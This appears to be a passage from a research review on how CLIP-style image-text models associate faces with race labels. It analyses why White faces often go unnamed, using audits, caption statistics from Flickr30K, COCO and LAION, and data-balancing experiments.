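"A photo of a person" is about as general as a caption can be, so it probably lies near the average. This would explain why its similarity to a face changed so little across the blended faces that Wolfe and colleagues made. A more specific text, such as "a photo of an East Asian person", should lie further out, and its similarity should be well above the person label's for some faces and well below it for others. "A photo of a White person" is an exception, because it names a race but its similarity changes almost as little across faces as the general text's does. Levi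 and Gilboa didn't test texts about race, so this explanation is an inference.

A little algebra shows what each kind of test can and can't separate. Scale every embedding to length 1. Let *a* be the average image embedding and *b* the average text embedding. A face is then *a* + *x*, where *x* is whatever sets it apart from the average image, and a text is *b* + *y*. The cosine similarity is the product of the two, which has four parts:

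cos(face, text) = a·b + a·y + x·b + x·y

| Part | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| a·b | The same for every face and text |
| a·y | How close this text is to images in general |
| x·b | How close this face is to texts in general |
| x·y | How well this face fits this text in particular |

Only the last part is about the match between a face and a text. If we rank faces by a single text, *x·b* still differs from face to face. Asian women could come first for "a photo of a person" because their portraits are slightly closer to texts of any kind. The averages for favourable descriptions, such as "a friendly person", are some evidence of this. They are highest for Asian faces and lowest for Black faces on all three sets. On CausalFace, they are 0.2407 for Asian faces, 0.2355 for White faces and 0.2322 for Black faces. These texts all describe people, so a text unrelated to the portraits, such as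 "a photo of a bridge", would be a better check.

If we instead rank several texts for a single face, *x·b* cancels but *a·y* doesn't. A text that is far from images in general will tend to rank low regardless of what the face looks like. This offset could make the White label score too low in both the person-label test and the test on blended faces.

The full association test, with two groups of faces and two sets of words, removes both unwanted parts because it subtracts in both directions. Wolfe and Caliskan used the single-target form to compare two groups of faces with one sentence about patriotism or immigration, so any difference in *x·b* between the groups stayed in the result. If the order found on CausalFace also holds for the Chicago portraits, this difference would exaggerate how much closer CLIP places White faces than Black faces to the patriotism sentence, and how much closer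 it places Asian faces than White faces to the immigrant sentence. It would understate how much closer CLIP places White faces than Asian faces to the patriotism sentence.

### Smiles, lighting and age

Hausladen and colleagues were mainly interested in social judgments, such as whether CLIP associates a face with being friendly or competent. They took adjectives from two psychological theories of how people judge each other and put them into sentences like "a photo of a friendly person". They measured each face's similarity to each sentence, then subtracted its similarity to the same sentence without the adjective. This removes *x·b*, and therefore the general advantage of some faces over others.

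To compare attributes, the researchers picked two pictures that differed in only one attribute and measured how much the scores changed, repeating this 1,000 times for each of eight social dimensions. The largest changes came from swapping one starting face for another of the same race and gender. Changing the smile had a larger effect than changing age. Age and lighting had about the same effect, although the difference between them was close to statistically significant (p = .06). The order depends partly on how much the generator varied each attribute, since going from a frown to a broad grin may be a bigger change than the steps in age.

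Lighting and head position mostly raise or lower CLIP's similarity scores for adjectives regardless of their meaning. Under even light, scores for favourable and unfavourable descriptions rose together, with a correlation of .93 between opposites. CLIP places opposite adjectives about as close together as adjectives with similar meanings, which helps explain this pattern. A high similarity to "friendly" therefore doesn't show by itself that CLIP treats a face as friendly, because the similarity to "unfriendly" may also be high. Smiling, however, generally raised the favourable scores and lowered the unfavourable ones.

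The effect of smiling also depends on the race and gender of the person pictured. Of the six groups, Black women had the lowest competence scores when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. A researcher could therefore conclude that CLIP associates Black women with competence less than any other group, or more, depending on how much the women in the photographs smiled. For unfavourable traits such as "dishonest" and "threatening", more smiling lowered the scores for men but raised them for Asian and Black women.

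Age produced unusual patterns for Black women too. Their competence scores fell more steeply with age than those of any other group. Their warmth scores were high in youth, low in middle age and higher again in old age, whereas White women's scores peaked in middle age.

The age patterns for Black women do not appear in FairFace or UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled differences between real photographs hide them. That may be right, since researchers can't adjust for expression, lighting or pose, which neither collection labels. But the patterns could also come from the image generator, for instance if it ages Black women's faces unrealistically. A controlled experiment shows what changed CLIP's scores on the generated pictures, but real faces might not have the same effect.

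In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues start from real photographs and edit only the facial features that signal race or gender. The rest of the picture, including the background and clothing, stays real and constant, but a generator still produces the edited face.

Of the 2022 results, the self-similarity figures are the most vulnerable to the problem of uncontrolled photographs. The tests of American identity are less vulnerable because they used the uniform Chicago portraits. The racial gap in the label test is also fairly reliable, since it has since reappeared on faces with matched expressions.

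### Other labels and other sentences

Adding one label can change a result greatly. Radford and colleagues used CLIP to sort FairFace photographs with 14 labels for race and gender, three for crime and four for animals. CLIP gave a crime or animal label to 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. For people aged 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for adults it hardly changed. Without a label that suited children, CLIP had assigned many of their pictures to unrelated labels. It may assign so many White faces to the person label for a similar reason, if "a photo of a White person" fits them poorly.

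*Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification* (2024) gives some support to this idea. It used CLIP with the D3G method to sort faces into seven racial groups, and tried prompts that mentioned different traits. With prompts that named the seven races, only 8.92% of White faces got the right label, compared with 66.42% of Black faces. Accuracy for White faces was lower with these prompts than with any others, and adding gender and age to the prompts improved overall accuracy the most. The figures reflect D3G as well as CLIP, so they can't be compared directly with those from OpenAI.

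The rest of the sentence may matter as much as the label. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested BERT, a text-only language model, for links between gender and four character traits. It found no bias with one set of sentence templates and bias on all four traits with another. Cutting the list of gendered word pairs from 94 to 7 made much less difference. CLIP learned from captions and may behave differently. But Wolfe and Caliskan used only one form of sentence for race, and nobody knows how much their 47.9% would change with another.

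The most useful variation would be to replace "White" with a synonym. Neither Wolfe and Caliskan nor Hausladen and colleagues tried "Caucasian" or "European American", which name the group without also naming a colour. If "a photo of a Caucasian person" scored higher than the person label for nearly all White faces, the high unmarked rate would seem to be due to the word "White". If the person label scored higher, the result would be harder to interpret, because "Caucasian" can also refer to people from the Caucasus and may be rare in ordinary captions. BLIP's captions included no term for White people's race, which suggests that the word "White" is not the only cause.

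## Do other CLIP-style models show the same associations?

Many other CLIP-style models contain racial associations, but these vary in strength and even direction. It is much less clear whether other models also leave White people's race unnamed. None of the audits described here compared several CLIP checkpoints on how often "a photo of a person" scores higher than a race label, and none repeated the test on blended faces. Hausladen and colleagues repeated the person-label test, but on the same checkpoint as Wolfe and Caliskan. The larger audits measured how closely models match people's impressions of faces, whether White faces lie closer to pleasant words, and how often a model labels someone a criminal.

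### Can the models tell who looks White?

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing markedness on many models. It covers 43 models: nine from OpenAI, 29 that other researchers trained on subsets of LAION (a public collection of captioned web images), and five versions of OpenAI's models with extra training on faces.

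The faces were 1,004 computer-generated portraits. At least 30 people had rated each one on 34 attributes, including how happy, how trustworthy and how White the person looked. To get a model's "White" rating for a portrait, the researchers took the portrait's similarity to "a photo of someone who is white" and subtracted its similarity to "a photo of someone". They ranked the portraits by this difference and calculated how strongly the ranking correlated with the one from human ratings.

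The table shows the average correlations for 27 of the LAION models, nine for each size of training set.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | .73 | .81 | .82 |
| Hispanic | .67 | .80 | .82 |
| Pacific Islander | .62 | .74 | .76 |
| Middle Eastern | .57 | .68 | .72 |
| Native American | .53 | .67 | .68 |
| Black | .37 | .35 | .41 |
| White | −.03 | .12 | .00 |

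The models agree well with people about who looks Asian or Hispanic, but on average they don't agree with people at all about who looks White. Individual models differ a lot. The best of those trained on 2.3 billion image-text pairs reached an agreement of .45, so others must have been well below zero.

This fits the 2022 study of blended faces, in which similarity to the White label hardly changed as a face became Whiter. The weakness is therefore not specific to OpenAI's model or its private data, and training on 29 times as many image-text pairs didn't remove it.

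However, these correlations don't measure how often White faces go unmarked. If similarity to "a photo of someone who is white" rose by 0.01 for every face, the ranking of the faces and the correlation would stay the same, but the White text would score higher than the plain one more often. A model with a correlation of zero could have any unmarked rate from 0% to 100%.

The low correlations for "Black" suggest that colour words may be part of the problem. "White" and "Black" are the only racial terms in the table that are also everyday colours, and they have the two lowest correlations. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues note that the models do worse on both terms, and on skin colour, than the agreement among human raters would lead one to expect. The result for "Black" could also be low because the image generator produced few Black faces. If so, the ranking would depend mostly on small differences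 between people whom nobody sees as Black, though this wouldn't explain the result for "White".

Two other attributes that people rated are relevant to the idea of a default: how typical each person looked, and how much the person looked like the rater. Most of the raters were White, and the faces they rated as White also tended to be the ones they thought looked like them. The models' average correlation with the human ratings was .13 or less for "typical" and slightly below zero for "looks like me". With these sentences, at least, the models don't reproduce a mostly White group's sense of who looks ordinary or familiar.

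### Are White faces closer to pleasant words?

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, measured racial association rather than markedness. They ran the embedding association test on 131 CLIP models with between 102 million and 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tests compare European Americans with African Americans, women with men, young people with old people, flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons. Each test measures which of the two is more strongly associated with pleasant things than with unpleasant ones. The researchers used both pictures and text to represent the groups and the pleasant and unpleasant things. This gave 26 tests per model, eight of them about race, and 3,406 results in all.

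In 79% of the results, the effect had the same direction as in people. The results include eight tests on flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, where the effects were large. Even if all the results from those eight tests matched the direction in people, at least 69% of the results on race, gender and age must have matched it too, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

For race alone, the average effect size was .25, with a standard deviation of .55. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third are negative.

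The direction of the association also depends on the test materials. When the test used pictures of faces and written words, as the 2022 study of blended faces did, the average for race was negative, meaning that Black faces were more strongly associated with pleasant words than White faces were. The 2022 study, however, had found an association between Black faces and unpleasant words in CLIP ViT-B/32.

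The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different faces and little can be inferred about any one model from an average over 131. Ghate and colleagues also put each word into sentences such as "This is the word happy", which don't resemble photo captions. Still, their result is relevant to a worry about the 2022 word list, which included "murder" and "prison". Their unpleasant words include "murderer", "homicide" and "terrorist", so crime words evidently don't guarantee a link with Black faces.

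Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies, so a test that should compare races only on pleasantness also contains pictures about race.

### How much depends on the training data?

Ghate and colleagues used a regression to predict the effect sizes from each model's training data, design and size. They compared every family of datasets with Conceptual 12M, a collection whose makers replaced people's names with a generic marker for a person. With the other factors held constant, models trained on DFN data had effect sizes .61 higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M. DFN's makers used a neural network to select the image-caption pairs that seemed best for training. Seven other families, including OpenAI's private data (.35) and LAION (.33), were between .31 and .40 higher. The differences among these seven are too small to suggest that OpenAI's data is worse than LAION.

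The study concludes that the choice of training data predicts bias better than anything else about a model. This may be true on average, but the regression gives each dataset a single figure for all 26 tests, so we can't tell which data leads to the strongest racial associations.

Models that do better on standard image tasks also have larger effects for flowers and insects (correlations of .44 to .69, depending on the materials) and for instruments and weapons (.71 to .82). For race, the correlation was significant only in the test that used pictures alone (.35). This pattern matters most for DFN, which produces accurate models, as its makers intended. Its high figure may therefore partly reflect stronger associations for flowers and insects. A regression on the race tests alone would settle whether it does.

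Two studies have compared OpenAI's data with LAION more directly. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested two models of the same design, each trained on about 400 million image-text pairs, and found that the LAION model gave people offensive labels slightly less often than OpenAI's did. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart trained on LAION. They measured how much the models' outputs for faces differed by race and gender, and named the source of the data as the key factor.

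These datasets aren't fully independent of OpenAI's. LAION used ViT-B/32, the checkpoint from the 2022 studies, to decide which pairs to keep. The MetaCLIP dataset started from the concepts that OpenAI used to collect its own data. The 131 models therefore provide far fewer than 131 independent tests.

### Does more data strengthen the associations?

Audits seem to have reached different results on the effect of more training data. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues found that models trained on more data match people's impressions more closely. Increasing the data from 80 million to 400 million image-text pairs produced a large and significant increase in this match for 17 of the 34 attributes. A further increase to 2.3 billion pairs made less difference overall, but the correlation for who looks trustworthy rose from .04 to .36.

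Ghate and colleagues report no significant effect of dataset size, using a significance threshold of .01. Their estimate is positive, with a p-value of .037, which would be significant at the usual threshold of .05. Several of their dataset families also come in only one size, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its source.

The two audits also measured different things. A model's agreement with people rises when it gets better at recognising smiles or long hair, which aren't racial associations. The correlations for "Black" and "White" didn't change significantly with the amount of data.

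Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, measured how often models label people as criminals. They tested 14 checkpoints, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B, with the 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Each model chose among "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". This tests one racial association but doesn't measure markedness, because none of the labels names a race.

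The table shows the percentage of men whom each model labelled "criminal".

| Model | Training data | Black | Latino | White | Asian | Gap between Black and White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 89.0 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 41.8 | 26 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 49.5 | 38.5 | 26.9 | 9.6 | 23 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 99.5 | 98.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 10 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 79.6 | 51.0 | 33.3 | 9.6 | 46 |
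| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 12.4 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 28.9 | 16 |

With more data, the rates fell for all four groups of men in the two smaller models and rose for all four in ViT-L/14. The study's abstract gives the rise in ViT-L/14 as 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but these figures are percentage points. The rate for Black men became six times as high.

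Black men have the highest rate in every row, and Asian men have the lowest. This order is more consistent than the effect of more data. In OpenAI's own test on FairFace, however, White faces got crime-related labels most often, perhaps because the labels for White people scored low. Here "human being" replaced the race labels, and White men did not have the highest rate, but this only weakly supports that explanation because the models and photographs were also different.

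In ViT-B/32, more data reduced the rate for every group but widened the gap between Black and White men from 10 points to 46.

The rise in the "criminal" label in ViT-L/14 is also less dramatic than it looks, because most of the men newly given that label had moved from another offensive one. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by about 63 points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by about 65 and the share labelled "human being" barely changed. The figures for Latino and White men follow the same pattern.

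The change was different for women. The share labelled "human being" fell by 56 percentage points among White women and 41 among Latina women, as more of them were labelled "criminal" or "suspicious person". White women had the largest increase in these two labels combined, which doesn't fit the abstract's emphasis on Black and Latino men.

The switch between the two offensive labels could come from an offset that differs between checkpoints. If "a photo of a criminal" moved closer to portraits of men, and "a photo of a suspicious person" moved further away, many men would switch labels regardless of race. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels, wording or models could easily reverse their results.

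The checkpoints differ in more than dataset size. Judging by their names, the LAION-2B models processed at least 32 billion examples in training, counting repeats, while the LAION-400M models processed about 13 billion. LAION-2B also includes looser matches between images and captions, because its makers lowered the minimum similarity score for a pair from 0.30 to 0.28. Any of these differences could have caused the change in the rates.

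### Does the size of the model matter?

Ghate and colleagues found no effect of the number of parameters (p = .59), and Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues found none either.

The second finding is weak evidence. It comes from 27 models with only three designs, two of which are almost the same size. The regression treats the sizes of the image encoder and the text encoder as separate factors, but both encoders are larger in the largest design, so their effects are nearly impossible to separate. The standard errors, calculated from the published figures, are about 3.7 and 5.5, although the correlations the regression predicts can only range from −1 to 1.

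Both regressions also assume that the amount of data has the same effect in small models as in large ones, which can be misleading. In the table of "criminal" labels, the rate for Black men changed with more data by −40 points in ViT-B/16, −20 in ViT-B/32 and +65 in ViT-L/14. These changes average about +2 points, so an audit that averages over many models can find no effect from the amount of data even when the effect in each model is large.

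*Data Matters Most* also found that a larger encoder reduced gender differences in OpenAI's CLIP but increased both gender and racial differences in OpenCLIP. Training OpenCLIP on LAION-2B instead of the smaller LAION-400M increased its bias further.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that more data helps small models and harms large ones. When trained on LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 labelled 42% of Asian men as criminals and ViT-B/32 labelled 89%, though each has about 150 million parameters. They differ mainly in patch size, and ViT-L/14 has both the smallest patches of the three and the most parameters, at 428 million. Several of the 14 checkpoints are also successive snapshots of the same training run. Measuring how much of the difference is due to chance would require training the same model on the same data several times.

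### Other languages

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Turkish and Xhosa. They used about 11,000 FairFace photographs and 4,934 from PATA, a collection made to measure stereotypes. Their texts were about crime, warmth ("a trustworthy person") and power ("a powerful person"), so they didn't measure markedness either.

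They conclude that multilingual models have stronger biases than English-only ones, but their figures don't clearly support this. The text gives 2.58 as the difference between men and women on crime for NLLB-CLIP, one of the models, but one table gives the same number as the difference between men and women on power, and another gives it as the difference between races on crime.

According to the text, every multilingual model also exceeds its English baseline on crime in every language. But in both tables, when the models are tested in English on FairFace, two of the three multilingual models show smaller racial differences on crime than any English-only model. The third, NLLB-CLIP, shows a smaller difference in one table and a larger one than most English-only models in the other.

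The method is unclear as well. According to the paper, each figure is the relative difference between two groups' average similarities to a text. For CLIP, such differences should be tiny, because its similarity scores for faces fall within a narrow range. If two groups averaged 0.24 and 0.23, the relative difference would be about 0.04. Yet the multilingual audit reports many values above 2 and one above 18. The researchers probably instead compared how often each group got a label. That measure can become very large when a label is rare. If a model labels 0.1% of one group and 1.8% of another as criminals, the relative difference is 17.

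Even with clearer figures, the audit might not reveal much about attitudes in other languages. The makers of all three models used captions translated from English, and one of the models, M-CLIP, learned to give a translated caption nearly the same embedding that CLIP gives the English original. If English captions don't mention White people's race, a model trained this way would probably reproduce that pattern in Hindi, regardless of how Hindi speakers write captions. The test sentences were also translated, by the AI model o3, and the researchers checked only a few of them.

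A better test of markedness in other languages would use models trained on captions that people wrote in those languages. It could compare "a photo of a person" with race labels in languages such as Hindi and Turkish. If White faces were the least marked in every language, the pattern couldn't come only from what English speakers leave out of captions.

### Newer encoders

Later models still show racial differences. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested several CLIP models and BLIP-2. On average, the models gave harmful labels to 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with lighter skin, and every model showed a difference in this direction. For BLIP-2, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. Its gap was smaller than average in percentage points (38 compared with 51), but it was nearly seven times as likely to give harmful labels to people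 with the darkest skin, compared with about three times for the average model. This audit concerns skin tone and offensive labels, which are related to race but separate from markedness.

Blurring faces in the training pictures doesn't prevent a model from learning about race. *DataComp* (2023), a project to find better ways of choosing training data, trained models on pictures with blurred faces. These models still classified faces as White or non-White much better than chance. They also labelled about a fifth of Black and East Asian men in FairFace as women. The older problem of non-human labels had almost disappeared, with a probability of at most 0.1% for any group. Birhane and colleagues also found scores close to zero for the animal labels.

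Ghate and colleagues provide some evidence on newer training data because they included models trained on WebLI, the multilingual collection behind Google's SigLIP encoders. SigLIP is trained to classify whether each image and caption match, instead of picking the right caption from a whole batch. In the regression, effect sizes were .39 higher for WebLI models than for models trained on Conceptual 12M, close to the .35 difference for OpenAI's data. The WebLI figure covers all 26 tests, so it doesn't show whether the racial associations are equally strong. The researchers took their measurements in August 2024, before Google released SigLIP 2. They didn't test whether the WebLI models prefer "a photo of a person" for White faces, though that test would be easy to run on any encoder that developers can download.

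## Where do these associations come from?

Studies of human captions provide strong evidence that people who caption photographs seldom mention that someone is White, but mention other people's race more often. A model trained to match pictures with captions could pick up this habit, which would explain why CLIP often leaves the race of White people unnamed. Whether CLIP did learn it from captions is harder to check, because OpenAI has never released CLIP's training data, and because White people's large share of the photographs could have much the same effect.

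### What people write about photographs

Flickr30K is a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by online workers. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) noticed that the workers seemed to mention a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian, and so sorted the photographs whose descriptions include the word "baby" and searched for terms such as "Asian baby". The percentages below are calculated from the resulting counts.

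| Babies | Photographs | Photographs where someone named race | Descriptions that named race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 (1.0%) | 0.2% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 (4.5%) | 2.7% |
| Black | 36 | 4 (11.1%) | 4.4% |

The numbers are small, and some of the Asian mentions describe the mother. The workers were told to write accurate descriptions without unfounded assumptions, but their instructions, reproduced in *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018), included no guidance on race. Julia Hockenmaier, who led the work on Flickr30K, told Motherboard that her team wanted factual descriptions and did not intend to collect stereotypes.

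The captions in COCO, a dataset used to train BLIP, show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched these captions for racial terms and checked by hand whether words like "white" referred to race. They estimate that caption writers mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appear Black and 0.03% of people who appear White, a ratio of 18 to 1. When the writers did describe someone as White, they also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time, as in "the white woman and Black woman".

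The habit isn't limited to English. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared Dutch, German and English descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K photographs. Dutch and German writers called people White only to contrast them with someone else in the picture, and English writers did the same with five exceptions. The researchers suggest that White is the unmarked default because White people are the majority in all three countries. They cite two other projects that fit this idea. In one, English speakers described a woman in a photograph as Asian, while Chinese speakers described her as middle-aged. In the other, Japanese workers often called the mostly Western scenes in COCO "foreign" or "overseas".

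Writers describing everyday photographs may have been responding to clothes or settings. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) ruled this out in *How Do We Talk About Other People?* by using the 597 standardized portraits from the Chicago Face Database. They asked workers in the United States and India to describe each portrait in ten words or short phrases. The table shows how often the American workers included at least one term for race, nationality or religion.

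| Portraits | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58% | 62% |
| Black | 42% | 40% |
| Latino | 31% | 39% |
| White | 39% | 28% |

The rates are far higher than in COCO, probably because a plain portrait offers little else to describe and the workers had to find ten things to say. The gap between Asian people and everyone else is large, but the rate for Black women did not differ significantly from the rate for White people. The workers named the race of White people fairly often, while BLIP's captions of the same portraits never mentioned it.

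### How a matching model learns from captions

It may seem obvious that a model trained on these captions would leave White people unmarked. But CLIP has to pick the right caption from a large batch, and a phrase that is common everywhere doesn't help it choose. With large batches and an ideal model, the score for a picture and a caption would be:

score = log(probability of the caption given the picture ÷ probability of the caption overall) + a constant

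The score is therefore high when a caption is more common for this picture than for pictures in general. Suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, each showing one person, and 80,000 of these people are White, 10,000 are Black and 10,000 belong to other groups. Suppose also that caption writers name race at the rates found in COCO, and always correctly.

| Caption | Share of all photographs | Share for White people | Ratio for a White face | Share for Black people | Ratio for a Black face |
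|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the person White | 0.024% | 0.03% | 1.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Calls the person Black | 0.054% | 0% | 0 | 0.54% | 10 |
| Names no race | about 99.9% | 99.97% | about 1 | 99.46% | about 1 |

For a Black face, the race label scores much higher than the text that names no race, but for a White face the two score nearly the same. With CLIP's scaling factor of 100, the cosine similarities would differ by 0.023 for the Black face and 0.002 for the White one. The small difference for the White face fits the unmarked rates of just over 50% that Hausladen and colleagues found for White faces in two of their image sets.

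This result doesn't depend on the unequal naming. If writers named race for 0.54% of White people as well, the ratio for a White face would still be 1.25, because the phrase would become more common by the same factor for White faces and in the whole collection. Each ratio is 1 divided by the group's share of the photographs, so it is 1.25 for White people, who make up 80%, and 10 for Black people, who make up 10%. An ideal model could therefore mark minorities more than White people even if writers named everyone's race equally often.

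Writers' habits can still matter in at least two ways. First, if people mostly write "White" to contrast two people in one picture, the word is less typical of a portrait of one White person. In the example, moving 26.9% of the mentions to pictures of mixed groups would lower the ratio from 1.25 to about 0.91, and the person label would have the higher score. Second, real models fall short of the ideal. They may learn very rare phrases poorly, and studies that link CLIP's preference for some labels to their frequency in training suggest that frequency doesn't fully cancel out.

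Something besides naming habits seems to influence CLIP's behaviour. The American workers named the race of Latino and White people about equally often, so the two groups should have similar unmarked rates if naming habits were the only cause. But Wolfe and Caliskan found rates of 47.9% for White faces and at most 5.0% for Latino ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the workers weren't writing web captions and a Latino face counts as marked even if CLIP prefers the wrong race label.

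### What the captions in LAION-400M show

To trace an association back to its source, researchers need to know who appears in the training pictures and what the captions say about them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, collected this information for the public dataset LAION-400M, of which they could still download about 91%. They worked in three steps:

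1. An object detector found about 277 million people. The researchers dropped those whose box was less than 30 pixels on its shorter side, which left 199,931,986 people in 107.5 million images.
2. Three AI models labelled samples of these people for perceived gender and race. The researchers kept mainly the cases where all three agreed and, for race, where the label also matched a keyword in the caption.
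3. They trained two classifiers on these cases, one for gender and one for race, and used them to label everyone.

On 648 images, the race classifier agreed with two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.64 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The low agreement between the annotators shows how subjective these labels are.

The classifier found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people. It labeled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share it labeled as Black, the next largest group. The true White share may be higher, because the classifier mistakenly put White people in the "unclear" category more often than people of other races.

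The researchers then looked at images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. The share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher among these images than in the whole dataset, and the share of Black people was 51% higher. The share was 13% to 20% higher for Latino, South Asian and Southeast Asian people, and 22% lower for White and East Asian people. Captions for images of Middle Eastern people were also the most negative in tone. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women of all groups.

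A caption can be included in these counts without describing the person pictured as a criminal. A caption with the word "assault" may describe a victim, a police officer or an actor, and the list includes words with harmless meanings, such as "battery" and "warrant". A matching model could still learn the association, because it matches whole captions to whole pictures.

Girrbach and colleagues estimate that such counts explain 60–70% of a model's gender bias. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the proportion of women in images captioned with that word. They then measured whether CLIP models trained on LAION-400M placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. For one such model, a linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures, and was best with pictures from LAION itself. Results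 for 12 CLIP models followed the same pattern.

That figure covers gender only. The researchers call their results for race inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. The figure also doesn't measure the share of bias that the captions cause. A line can fit well even if the model shifts every word towards men, and words that appeared equally often with men and women tended to lie closer to men in CLIP. For crime words and personality traits, the correlation was positive but low.

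The caption explanation concerns how often captions name each group's race, which Girrbach and colleagues also did not count. Their labels would make such a count possible, but the race classifier learned from people whose captions contained a racial term or a country name, so it may be best at recognising people whose race or origin writers tend to mention.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can count the racial terms in it. The closest public substitute may be MetaCLIP's data, which its makers selected to resemble OpenAI's, as Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) explain in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. Counting the terms there would give an estimate for CLIP, but it could miss anything peculiar to the original data.

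### Rare faces and filtered data

Two other explanations concern which pictures are in the training data. Some groups may appear too rarely, or the programs that filter web data may keep some kinds of image-text pairs more often than others. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Unmarked rates | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Writers name race unevenly | Lowest for groups whose race writers name most | Highest for those groups, because their images share a word |
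| Some groups are rare | Lowest for the rarest groups, if the model is close to ideal | Highest for the rarest groups, because the model learns less about how they differ |
| Filters favour some pairs | Depends on the filter | Depends on which pictures remain |

Rarity is a well-supported explanation for self-similarity, since White faces are also the most spread out in a face-recognition model trained without captions. But if OpenAI's data resembled LAION-400M, rarity predicts the wrong order for the other groups. Black people are the second-largest group in that dataset, so they should have the highest unmarked rate and the lowest self-similarity after White people. In CLIP, Middle Eastern faces have a higher unmarked rate than Black faces, and both Middle Eastern and Latino faces have lower self-similarity than Black faces. A group's resemblance to White people may matter as well as its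 size.

Filtering image-caption pairs by CLIP's similarity scores, as LAION's makers did, could strengthen markedness in later models. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a photograph of an Asian woman scores 0.29 with "a woman on a bench" and 0.31 with "an Asian woman on a bench". The filter would keep only the caption that names her race. Adding "White" to a caption for a White woman would raise the score less, so it would be less likely to lift the caption over the threshold. Later models would then be trained on captions that name race even more unevenly than the unfiltered ones. None of the studies discussed here tested this, and such filtering can't explain markedness in the original CLIP, which came before LAION.

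Filtering training data seems to affect how much models rely on misleading associations. Sarridis and colleagues tested how well 194 models could identify the type of car in a picture when the background and nearby objects can be misleading. For the worst-affected combination of car, background and object, models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The models also differed in other ways, so filtering may not account for the whole gap. The study didn't test race, and a filter that helps with cars could still make racial markedness worse.

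### Experiments that change the data

Retraining a model on altered data is the best way to find out what causes an association. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models for this purpose, most of them on a billion image-text pairs. They weighted each pair so that men and women would be equally common and gender would no longer correlate with occupation, then sampled pairs according to these weights, which removed about 10% of the data.

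Balancing the training data reduced both kinds of bias measured. The first, a general lean towards "man" or "woman" in pictures that give no evidence of either, depended mainly on the last data the model saw, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The second, the link between gender and occupations, changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last.

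The links with occupations were also hard to remove. In one test, the researchers showed a model a man and a woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between choosing the man and choosing the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace and from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace. One possible reason is that associations can be indirect. A model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers also tried to remove these indirect links, but they conclude that balancing the data is not enough to make a model's behaviour fair.

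These experiments show that training data causes at least part of the gender bias, but they didn't measure markedness or test race. Their closest result to a default is the general lean towards one gender, which changed quickly. If the low score of "a photo of a White person" is a similar lean, brief training on different captions might correct it.

*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) repeated an experiment that gave CLIP further training on medical images. Accuracy improved for the racial groups, but measures of fairness between groups did not always improve, and results varied considerably between training runs. The experiment did not test markedness.

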